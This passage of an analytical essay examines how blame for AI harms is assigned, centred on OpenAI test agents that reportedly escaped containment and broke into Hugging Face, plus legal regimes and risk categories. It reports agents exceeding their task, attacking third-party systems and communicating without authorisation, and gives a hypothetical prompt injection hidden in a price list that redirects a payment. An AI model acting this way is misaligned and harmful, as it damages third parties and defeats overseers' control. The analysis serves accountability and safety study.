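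Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable has good support in OpenAI's documents. Before California sued, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Calling the attack "entirely" foreseeable goes too far if it means that OpenAI should have expected the agents to attack Hugging Face in this way, but it is fairer if it means only that agents that had escaped before were likely to escape again.

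The claim about culture needs other evidence. The published timeline shows that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the outage, but not why. Managers may have been rushing to release new models, or they may have believed they had fixed the problem. Internal messages from 5 to 7 July could settle this, and a lawsuit is one way to obtain them.

Some of the incidents in the complaint happened too late to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. On 20 September, the state alleges, another agent escaped during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but nobody stopped the run for another two hours. This would be evidence about whether OpenAI had learned from the July attack. The complaint also says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. That would count as a warning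 only if OpenAI knew about it at the time.

Bonta's statement describes the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases in which OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, since the state also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. The state's other demands are likely to matter more. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from unlawful practices.

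OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem known to "every major AI lab", CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on California's allegations that the company broke the law and created a public nuisance.

### Did OpenAI launder its agency?

The first of Rubel and colleagues' five conditions is that the institution was morally responsible for the relevant domain. OpenAI meets this condition because it trained the models and ran the tests. It also gave the agents a causal role, which satisfies the second condition.

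The third condition requires OpenAI to have ascribed some morally relevant quality to the agents. In most of Rubel and colleagues' examples, the institution presents its process as neutral or reliable, but OpenAI presented its agents as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative" and capable of acting without human direction. That description makes the agents' actions seem independent of the company, though it would not make anyone trust them. The condition therefore holds if autonomy counts as morally relevant. This seems reasonable, since people often excuse one party when another acted on its own initiative.

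The fourth condition is that OpenAI obscured how far it caused the result, and the evidence for this is mixed. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described efforts to "understand and address misaligned model activity". "Misaligned" means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, so the phrase places the fault in the model. In its own post, however, OpenAI attributes much of the misalignment to training, which had rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment in order to cheat. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages arose from training agents to work together.

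Pusateri's comment about "every major AI lab" has a similar effect. Other companies may well find it as hard to train models that stay within their instructions, but they did not decide to run OpenAI's tests without monitors or to resume them on 7 July.

On the other hand, nearly all of the facts that make these phrases look evasive come from OpenAI. A company that wanted to hide its part in the attack would hardly have published that its own staff advised against stopping the test. OpenAI disclosed in its long reports what it obscured in its short statements. Far more people will see a spokesperson's sentence in a news story than read a 37-page report, but anyone who wants to question the company can find the material to do so.

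The case therefore depends on the fifth condition, whether OpenAI failed to give an adequate account of what it was responsible for. It published a detailed chronology, gave outside researchers enough access to write a long report, and paused some of its training at what it says was significant cost. The pause is evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously, but it does not explain any of the decisions that led to the incident.

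Two of those decisions still need a better explanation. OpenAI says it disabled safeguards so that the tests would reflect what the models could really do. This makes sense for a filter that blocks hacking, but a monitor that only watches for danger would not have made the agents perform worse. OpenAI acknowledges in its August post that the monitors were not running, but does not say why. It also does not say who decided it was safe to resume the tests, or on what evidence. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early signs.

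On this evidence, OpenAI did not launder its agency over the break-in as a whole. In Rubel and colleagues' example, a department chair arranged matters so that her colleagues would not know what to ask, whereas OpenAI disclosed the information behind most of its critics' questions. However, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, although it had told investigators about more than 80. Some of the others may have been trivial or still under investigation. If OpenAI withheld serious ones, the public could not have known to ask about them, and the charge of laundering would be much stronger.

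### The staff on call

No individual has become the public face of the failure, as the safety driver did after the death in Tempe. The most likely candidates are the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI did not name them in its report and described the failure as a weakness in how the company escalated warnings.

The staff's advice looks bad in hindsight, because they had worked out that the agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so some hacking was to be expected, and the staff may not have known that another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. It is also unclear how much authority the staff had. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were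 unclear.

Blaming them would be fair if they had the authority to stop the test and knew that agents had already reached the internet. If they lacked either, blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone.

OpenAI's new procedures increase this risk. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because an unsure responder has to stop the run. But pausing an important run is expensive, and a responder who often does so over false alarms may come under pressure to be less cautious. If that responder then lets a real attack continue, the company will be able to point to a written rule that he or she broke. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would leave fewer of these decisions to tired engineers at night.

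Blame could also fall on people outside OpenAI. The agents used 14 Hugging Face credentials that they found in a public dataset, and OpenAI's report repeatedly describes such credentials as "publicly exposed". Whoever exposed them was careless. Hugging Face's software also had flaws, and so did JFrog's software service. None of this reduces OpenAI's fault for letting the agents out.

### Anthropic and Meta

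Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in "misconfigured" evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic's "misconfigured" puts the fault in the set-up of the test, while OpenAI's "misaligned" puts it in the model. Anthropic concedes more about human error, because models do not configure their own tests, so some person or company must have made a mistake. The word still does not identify who made it, and it leaves out the model's part. A wrong setting may give an agent access to a stranger's computer, but the agent still has to break in. A full account would cover both the set-up and the model's actions, and explain why nobody noticed for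 months if the first breach was in April.

Meta attributed its own incident to Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. Whether that was fair depends on what Irregular controlled. In OpenAI's incident, the company alone decided which safeguards to switch off, how to isolate the agents, whether to monitor them and when to stop. When a developer hires an outside tester, the two may divide these decisions. If Irregular built the test environment and left open a route to the internet that it could have closed, it deserves blame for that. If Meta required the environment or settings that Irregular used, or did not pass on something it knew about the model's behaviour, Irregular had too little control to deserve all the blame.

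Even in the version least favourable to Irregular, Meta would bear some responsibility, because it developed the model, and a developer that gives a contractor a dangerous model can insist on seeing how the contractor will contain it. Blaming a contractor may still shift blame away from the developer, as the Dutch experiment on algorithms from outside suppliers suggests.

A testing firm can defend itself more easily than a clerk or a safety driver, because it can publish its own account and hire lawyers. But it depends on AI companies for access and probably for much of its income, so it may hesitate to contradict a client in public.

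### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists often described the agents as "rogue". When Bonta announced California's lawsuit, he complained that accounts of the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He wanted people to see the attack as the predictable result of how OpenAI worked.

The word "rogue" suggests that an otherwise sound system contained one bad element. It can make a company look like a victim of its own product, just as a bank may present itself as the victim of a "rogue trader". It also exaggerates how far the agents departed from what OpenAI had trained and told them to do, which was to hack, to persist and, in some settings, to cooperate. They went wrong in attacking real systems that belonged to other people, and in cooperating where OpenAI had not allowed it.

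But the word also describes something real. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and writing that "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would suggest that somebody did. Some agents generated reasoning that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, while others declined to take part. Delangue told CBS News that he thought it was the first time "something quite autonomous" had done anything like this. A word that distinguishes such behaviour from an ordinary bug and from an attack ordered by a person is useful to anyone trying to prevent similar attacks.

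It is also doubtful that the word "rogue" reduces the blame on companies. OpenAI does not use it in its August post. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) uses it to summarise LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. Used this way, the word makes OpenAI look worse. Carro and Lagnado's experiment is consistent with this, since participants blamed the developer more than the AI that had decided by itself to rob a bank.

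Their participants, however, had read that the developer was negligent, while readers of a headline about rogue agents may learn nothing about the developer. A reporter could avoid most of the problem with a slightly longer sentence, such as "Agents that OpenAI was testing without its usual monitoring broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to."

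## How AI risk categories assign responsibility in advance

Journalists called OpenAI's agents "rogue" after the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers and regulators also have labels, such as "misuse" and "accident", for AI harms that have not happened yet, and people can use these labels to explain real incidents. People who start from a label look first at the party associated with it, and critics argue that they may also blame that party before anyone has established the facts.

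### How four documents sort the risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt politics. In an accident, a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. They objected that both categories tend to cover only the "last step in a causal chain", and added a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition around a technology.

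Their historical example is the First World War. In one interpretation that historians still debate, the railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the worst risks into four groups. Malicious use covers terrorists, but also governments and companies that use AI to entrench their own power. The AI race covers competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents caused by complex technology and the institutions that develop it, especially where safety culture is weak. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control, perhaps because the systems pursue a badly chosen goal to an extreme.

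Misalignment falls mostly under rogue AIs in that scheme. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition would make it a kind of accident. Bengio and colleagues similarly put both ordinary unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions". Their other two categories are malicious use and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include job losses and weaker critical thinking.

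Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code for the European Union. The chapter sorts the most serious risks by the type of danger, regardless of who or what causes it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers (the companies that put models on the market) must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these are still among the broader types of risk that providers have to consider.

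Bengio and colleagues point out in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. The EU's rules therefore require a particular company to assess a systemic risk, whereas their report treats it mostly as a matter for society as a whole.

The four documents also differ on where to put a company's decision to release a product too early:

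| Document | Categories | Where a rushed release belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident, structural risk | Structural risk |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | No risk category; they discuss pressure for speed as an obstacle to managing risk |
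| EU code | Four specified dangers, plus broader types of risk | No category of its own |

### One payment under four labels

These documents mostly concern disasters, but people can apply the same labels to a smaller incident. Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy materials. A stranger hides an instruction in a supplier's online price list, in text too faint for a person to notice, stating that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent reads the page, changes the account number in the company's records and prepares a payment of $48,000 for timber. An employee in accounts sees the correct supplier name, amount and order number, but nothing on the screen shows that the bank account is new. He approves the payment, and the money goes to the stranger.

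The agent's developer knew about this kind of trick, which security researchers call prompt injection. The company had planned three more weeks of prompt injection tests, but released the agent early because a rival had just launched a similar one.

| Label | What is true about it | Whose conduct comes first | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A stranger committed fraud | The stranger's | Neither laundering nor a crumple zone |
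| Misalignment | The agent did something that neither company wanted | The model's | Agency laundering |
| Accident | Nobody at either company meant to lose the money | The employee's or a tester's | Moral crumple zone |
| Structural risk | Competition encouraged an early release | No one's in particular | Usually neither |

A fraud investigator would trace the bank account, while a misalignment specialist would study the agent's training and written reasoning. An internal auditor looking into an accident would review the employee's approval records, and a policy analyst would compare the two developers' release dates. Each could do the job well and find something true.

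If both companies call the incident misuse, they can present themselves as victims of a crime, which they are. The stranger is not a moral crumple zone, because he controlled what he did and deserves the blame. Neither company has attributed its own decision to a machine. But the stranger's guilt does not explain why the developer cancelled its tests, or why the furniture maker let an agent change bank details without a second check.

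Misalignment fits the case least well, because the agent may have had no aim except to follow instructions and failed to tell whose instructions counted. If the developer says only that its model was misaligned, it comes close to laundering its agency, because it blames the system for the loss without explaining why it sold that system when it did. OpenAI's spokesperson used similar wording about the break-in at Hugging Face, although the company disclosed far more in its report.

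Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the accident perspective draws attention to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. People often look first at whoever was nearest to the failure, as they did in the accidents Elish studied. Here that is the employee, or perhaps a tester who worked on the agent. But the employee's bosses chose what appeared on his screen, and the tester's bosses chose the release date.

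Bengio and colleagues list automation bias under systemic risks, as a danger to people's ability to make informed choices. On that view, widespread use of AI is part of the reason people trust an agent too readily. But this employee had no contrary evidence to ignore when he clicked, so it is unfair to say even that he trusted the agent too readily.

If the developer says it had no choice because of the race, it is making an excuse but probably not laundering its agency. Laundering requires an institution to give some process a role in its own domain, and the developer did not set up the competition. The excuse is closer to claiming a responsibility gap, and that claim is weak because a manager picked the release date.

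Still, if the developer had waited, the furniture maker might have bought the rival's agent and lost the same money. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that in many situations the risk would barely change if only one party behaved differently. This is a good argument for a testing rule that binds both developers, but it doesn't clear the one that hurried of responsibility. If the cancelled tests would have exposed the weakness, cancelling them was a necessary part of what actually led to the loss, and therefore a cause under the criterion that Porter and colleagues suggest.

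### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The claim that labels shift blame is mostly an inference by critics. None of the four documents says that only the party suggested by a label is responsible. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, drew this inference about existential risk, the danger of AI causing human extinction. He expects any such catastrophe to come from reckless or negligent deployment by people who should have known better. In his view, "accident" makes this sound unforeseeable, "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a supervillain, and neither word describes people who accept some danger to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

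Several readers disagreed in the comments on his post. Steven Byrnes said that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and pointed out that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah made a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and blame on Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that no person or organisation had done wrong.

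Krueger called this a good point. But he worried that without the idea of structural risk, people would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful. He also clarified that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

Byrnes is right that the word "accident" does not prevent blame. But Three Mile Island also gives Krueger's view a little support, because prominent accounts of that accident blamed the operators more than the managers who had kept the reactor running. People who call something an accident may still look for someone to blame, and they may blame the wrong person.

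A harsher word could also backfire. Rob Bensinger, another reader, predicted that if people talked about "recklessness risk", AI researchers who did not feel reckless at work would conclude that it did not apply to them. Nobody in the discussion had data on how the public understands any of these terms. Carro and Lagnado's experiments come closest, but they varied what the user and the AI did rather than the terms used to describe it. A direct test would give all participants the same story about the furniture maker and change only the label.

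### Users and warning notices

The clearest complaint about "misuse" concerns ordinary customers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that AI companies treat harms as failures of individual responsibility. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a US Senate hearing that the company wants to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". From this they infer that if someone misused the tool, the blame would probably fall on the user rather than on inadequate safeguards.

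Their examples include ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time, usually in products designed to sound confident. Someone who believes such an answer has no bad intent and may not easily be able to tell it is wrong. Calling this misuse would put an honest customer in the same category as the stranger with the hidden text, and could make the customer a moral crumple zone.

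Maitra and colleagues accept that users are sometimes responsible. For example, courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI, because lawyers have a professional duty to check. It seems right to distinguish between users in this way, since a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, but a teenager using a companion app can do little with a notice that the AI is not a real person.

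They also argue that focusing on individuals draws attention away from institutions, citing research on climate debates. Carro and Lagnado's findings give some reason to doubt this, since their participants heavily blamed both a criminal user and a negligent developer. But someone reading about a "misuse" incident may never learn what the developer did.

### Causes and culprits

The best defence of the categories is that they exist to prevent harm, not to identify culprits. A fire brigade has to distinguish arson from faulty wiring because an electrician cannot stop an arsonist. It can record a fire as arson and still ask why the landlord locked the back door. Similarly, training an agent to obey its owner perfectly would not help if the owner were the fraudster. Byrnes adds that many newcomers assume warnings about AI must be about villains, so researchers need a way to say they also mean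 harms nobody wanted.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduce their categories as four sources of risk that "warrant intervention", and their proposals extend responsibility beyond the obvious party. In their section on malicious use, they recommend making developers legally liable, because developers have more control over a general-purpose system and are often better placed to reduce the danger. In their section on the AI race, they warn that military leaders could escape accountability for war crimes by blaming failures in automated systems, which would be agency laundering, though they do not use that term.

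This answers the charge that the documents themselves excuse developers. But after an incident, a company can still choose one label for a short press statement and leave out the rest of the analysis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought that the focus on misuse and accidents had narrowed prevention by encouraging ethical guidelines and the punishment of individuals over measures aimed earlier in the causal chain.

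Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system for Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural analysis also explains why Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that sudden stops would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

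This structural explanation involves more people than the technical one, so it need not leave everyone blameless. It becomes an excuse if analysts blame "pressure" without asking who applied it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. The comparison is helpful for prevention but misleading about responsibility, because executives set the deadlines that create pressure, while nobody makes a mountain steep.

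*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written with Jess Whittlestone, notes that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category defined by how much structure matters would have vague boundaries. The overlap does not hinder prevention, because the furniture maker can fix its approval screen while a regulator works on testing rules. But in a dispute about blame, it lets a company choose the label that suits it without saying anything false.

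### When a warning makes the developer more responsible

A developer that publicly warns of misalignment makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have known, even if the warning might seem like an excuse prepared in advance. Knowledge is one of the conditions of blame. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. According to ALLAI, companies that sign the EU code must also write scenarios of how each systemic risk could occur in real settings.

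In the furniture maker's case, the strongest evidence against the developer is its own test plan, which identified planted instructions as a danger and scheduled three weeks of work on them. Because of that plan, the developer can't argue that the trick was new to it, and a critic only has to ask why the work stopped.

How much a warning adds to someone's responsibility depends on whether that person received it and could act on it. The developer could have finished its tests, and the furniture maker could have stopped the agent from changing bank details if the developer had warned it. The employee could have done neither, and even with a warning in the agent's manual, he would not have seen the new account number on his screen. A vague warning also counts for less than a specific one, because a buyer who reads that "models may be misaligned" learns almost nothing about which permissions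 to remove.

If warnings count against the companies that issue them, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to write fewer. A duty to assess particular risks reduces this problem, because a company that writes nothing has then failed in its duty. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also calls for clear allocations of responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risk, at senior management level where appropriate.

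### The category that names the institution

Organisational risk is the best counterexample to the claim that risk categories protect institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues include companies that fail to invest in safety research or suppress internal concerns, and they recommend internal and external audits. They cite Three Mile Island as an organisational accident. They also mention an incident at OpenAI in which researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward while tidying up code. Overnight, a model meant to produce helpful text learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Investigators who treated the incident as misalignment would start with the model's strange behaviour, while those who treated it as an organisational failure would also ask why nothing stopped the run.

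Even so, an institution's decision can be placed in a different category. Hendrycks and colleagues use organizational risks to show that disasters happen without competitive pressure, and they put decisions made under such pressure in the AI race category. They describe competitive environments that "compel" actors to deploy unsafe AI. In the furniture maker's case, the cancelled tests could count as a failure of safety culture or as a product of the race. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the first names the developer, which gives the developer an obvious reason to prefer the second.

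Calling a risk "organizational" also does not guarantee that an account of it will start with management. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at Chernobyl an "inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled a safety test. This wording puts the crew first, so a reader has to look past them to ask who failed to prepare them.

### Psychological words for AI agents

"Misaligned" and "rogue" belong to a larger vocabulary that describes AI agents as if they were people. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that words such as "learning", "trust" and "values" lead organisations to manage agents like employees. An employer may reasonably give more authority to someone who has behaved well for a year, but the same record for an agent shows only how it performs under the conditions it has operated in. Lasser-Chere and colleagues would replace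 "trustworthiness" with "performance-based reliability" and "decision" with "output selection".

They claim that psychological vocabulary enables "institutional responsibility laundering", whether or not anyone intends it, because it shifts liability away from the people who configure and deploy an agent. This concept is broader than agency laundering as Rubel and colleagues define it. Under their definition, a manager who says "the agent decided" out of habit, but then fully explains why the company used it, has not laundered agency.

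Lasser-Chere and colleagues also use "moral crumple zone" differently from Elish, whose term refers to a human operator. They apply it to blame that lands on the AI agent, which cannot bear it, so nobody answers for the harm. They acknowledge in one passage that this is an "inversion" of her idea, but they use the term without that qualification in their advice to policymakers. They are describing something much closer to agency laundering. The distinction matters in practice because an operator in Elish's sense needs protection from unfair blame, while the remedy for blaming an agent is to find the people behind it.

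Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure whether different words change how people assign blame. Its main example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused" and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think a statistical description would have drawn attention to other remedies, such as software that detects unusual output. They concede that they cannot show the wording affected any engineering decision, and that the limit made sense under either description. Two of them work for Redpanda, and the paper directs readers to a Redpanda-branded control system for agents.

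Their reading of the EU's AI Act is less convincing. They object that the Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully" manipulative techniques, as though the systems had intentions. But the Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using such a system, which only people and organisations can do. They themselves quote a passage stating that a provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm for the ban to apply.

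They are more convincing when they warn against treating an agent's explanation of itself as independent evidence, since the same system produces both the behaviour and the explanation. Some newspapers made a similar mistake when they reported Grok's generated "apology" as if it came from xAI.

They propose a chain of responsibility from every output to "a named individual". At the furniture maker, the easiest person to name is the employee who approved the payment. If he is formally responsible for an account number he never saw, the reform has created a moral crumple zone in Elish's original sense. Lasser-Chere and colleagues write elsewhere that responsibility should rest with the people who configure a system, and they favour strict liability for firms. Applied consistently, that view would instead name whoever gave the agent permission to change bank details.

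## Laws and procedures that name the responsible party

After the furniture maker lost its money, both companies could choose the label that suited them. A law can limit that choice in advance by barring certain excuses or deciding who pays. But a rule that stops a company from blaming its software may still let it blame an employee. Requiring an employee to check the software may encourage the company to do so.

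### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses said in *AB 316* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Its only example of a defendant trying it is Air Canada, and it repeats the mistake of treating the tribunal's paraphrase as the airline's own words.

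Under the law, defendants can still raise every other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allows.

A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI would do. This is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, but it is harder to use to avoid questions, because a company has to discuss what it tested and what warnings it received to show that a harm was unforeseeable. In California's suit against OpenAI, for example, that discussion would have to cover the earlier escapes.

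The exception for other people's fault is more worrying. If the customer who lost his benefits sued the firm that made the matching software, the firm could not blame the software, but it could argue that the clerk should have caught the mistake. AB 316 makes agency laundering harder, but it still lets defendants use a person as a moral crumple zone. It may also give them a stronger reason to look for a human to blame.

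The clerk also "used" the software, so the ban applies to her too. If the customer sued her, she could not argue that the system had acted by itself, but she could still argue that her employer never showed her the payroll record. The customer would probably sue the employer instead, because it has more money and is usually liable for its staff's mistakes.

### AI personhood and the law of agency

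Some states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have also ruled out making AI a legal person. Utah's law does the same for plants, land and the weather. These laws would stop a company from presenting its software as a separate defendant with no money. They change little for now, because no legal system treats AI as a person.

Laws and procedures that name the responsible party also do not determine whom people blame instead of the AI. Some mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study shifted blame from the AI to the victim or the user.

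Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, might seem a natural way to deal with AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She chooses a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. Her employer never mentioned price, but her choice was reasonable, so she probably had implied authority to make it, and the employer has to cover the cost. If she had exceeded her authority, she might have had to cover it herself.

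Desai and Riedl argue that this law fits software only by analogy. Unlike a human agent, software cannot agree to act for someone, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it from doing the job badly. Applying the law literally could also help companies avoid responsibility. If an AI agent ordered a thousand pizzas and its user said the agent had exceeded its authority, the restaurant would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. Desai and Riedl warn that treating software as human could lead to legal personhood and "liability shields".

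They would rather use agency law as a list of problems to solve and rely partly on technical limits. For example, a shop could set its API, the channel through which other programs send it requests, to refuse very large orders, whatever the customer's agent tried to do. This works well for ordinary shopping, where the seller controls the channel. It is less reassuring after the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in the software meant to contain them. When a limit fails, somebody also has to pay for the resulting harm.

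### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the operator directly. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control a vehicle but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. That person commits no offence if the vehicle drives badly.

The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how the vehicle drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* adds that a company's false safety information can lead to criminal liability if it causes death or serious injury.

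The user keeps some protection after taking over. Suppose the car steers towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel too late. The user is guilty of an offence only if they then drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. This rule partly addresses Elish's complaint that people expect a pilot to outperform an autopilot that has just disengaged.

The handover is still a weakness. The car can issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period. When the period ends, the user normally loses the immunity, even if they have not taken over. The autopilot guidance that Elish criticised works in much the same way. The Act restores the immunity if the vehicle then breaches certain conditions of its authorisation. But a user who claims the basic immunity in court has to prove that the period had not ended, and the evidence will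 probably be in the company's data.

The immunity also covers only authorised vehicles. The safety driver in Tempe was supervising an unfinished test system, and McGee was using a driver-assistance feature that required his attention, so neither would have qualified. People who supervise machines that are not yet good enough to be authorised may need protection from unfair blame the most.

The immunity did not take effect when the Act passed. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

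### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Unlike the British immunity, which concerns punishment, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) concerns compensation. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause, even if they were careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

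Article 13 contains the most useful rule against moral crumple zones. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. Under this rule, if a court had found the car in *Benavides v. Tesla* defective, Tesla would have owed all $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. Tesla could have tried to recover part of this from McGee, but blaming him would not have reduced what it owed the victims. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the manufacturer remains fully liable even if a hacker exploits a weakness, so calling an incident "misuse" would not help the manufacturer.

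The rule does not protect operators who are themselves injured. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, a court could have reduced or denied his compensation because of his own fault.

The directive also makes it harder to hide evidence. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This rule would have given Tesla a strong reason to find its crash data. German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This should help when many companies contributed to a product. Manufacturers also cannot use a contract to exclude their liability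 to the victim. For the harms the directive covers, this addresses Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property and data that they do not use purely for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that money lost through an AI agent is not covered, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. The man whose benefits stopped could not claim for his missing payments. The furniture maker could not recover its $48,000, and Hugging Face could not claim at all.

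A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence resembles a responsibility gap written into law. In the case of the learning toy, the result might depend on whether the court describes the defect as the particular habit that hurt the child, which no test could have revealed, or as the toy's tendency to pick up habits, which the manufacturer knew about. The second description seems better, because the manufacturer chose to sell a toy that kept learning. Countries may drop this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

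The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December, but many will be late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, although Reed Smith had already added Lithuania. Germany published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

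### How an oversight rule can create a crumple zone

The EU's AI Act regulates companies before any harm occurs. It leaves liability to other laws, mostly national ones, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. The Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that decide whether to grant or withdraw public benefits.

Article 14 requires the provider, here the firm that made the software, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

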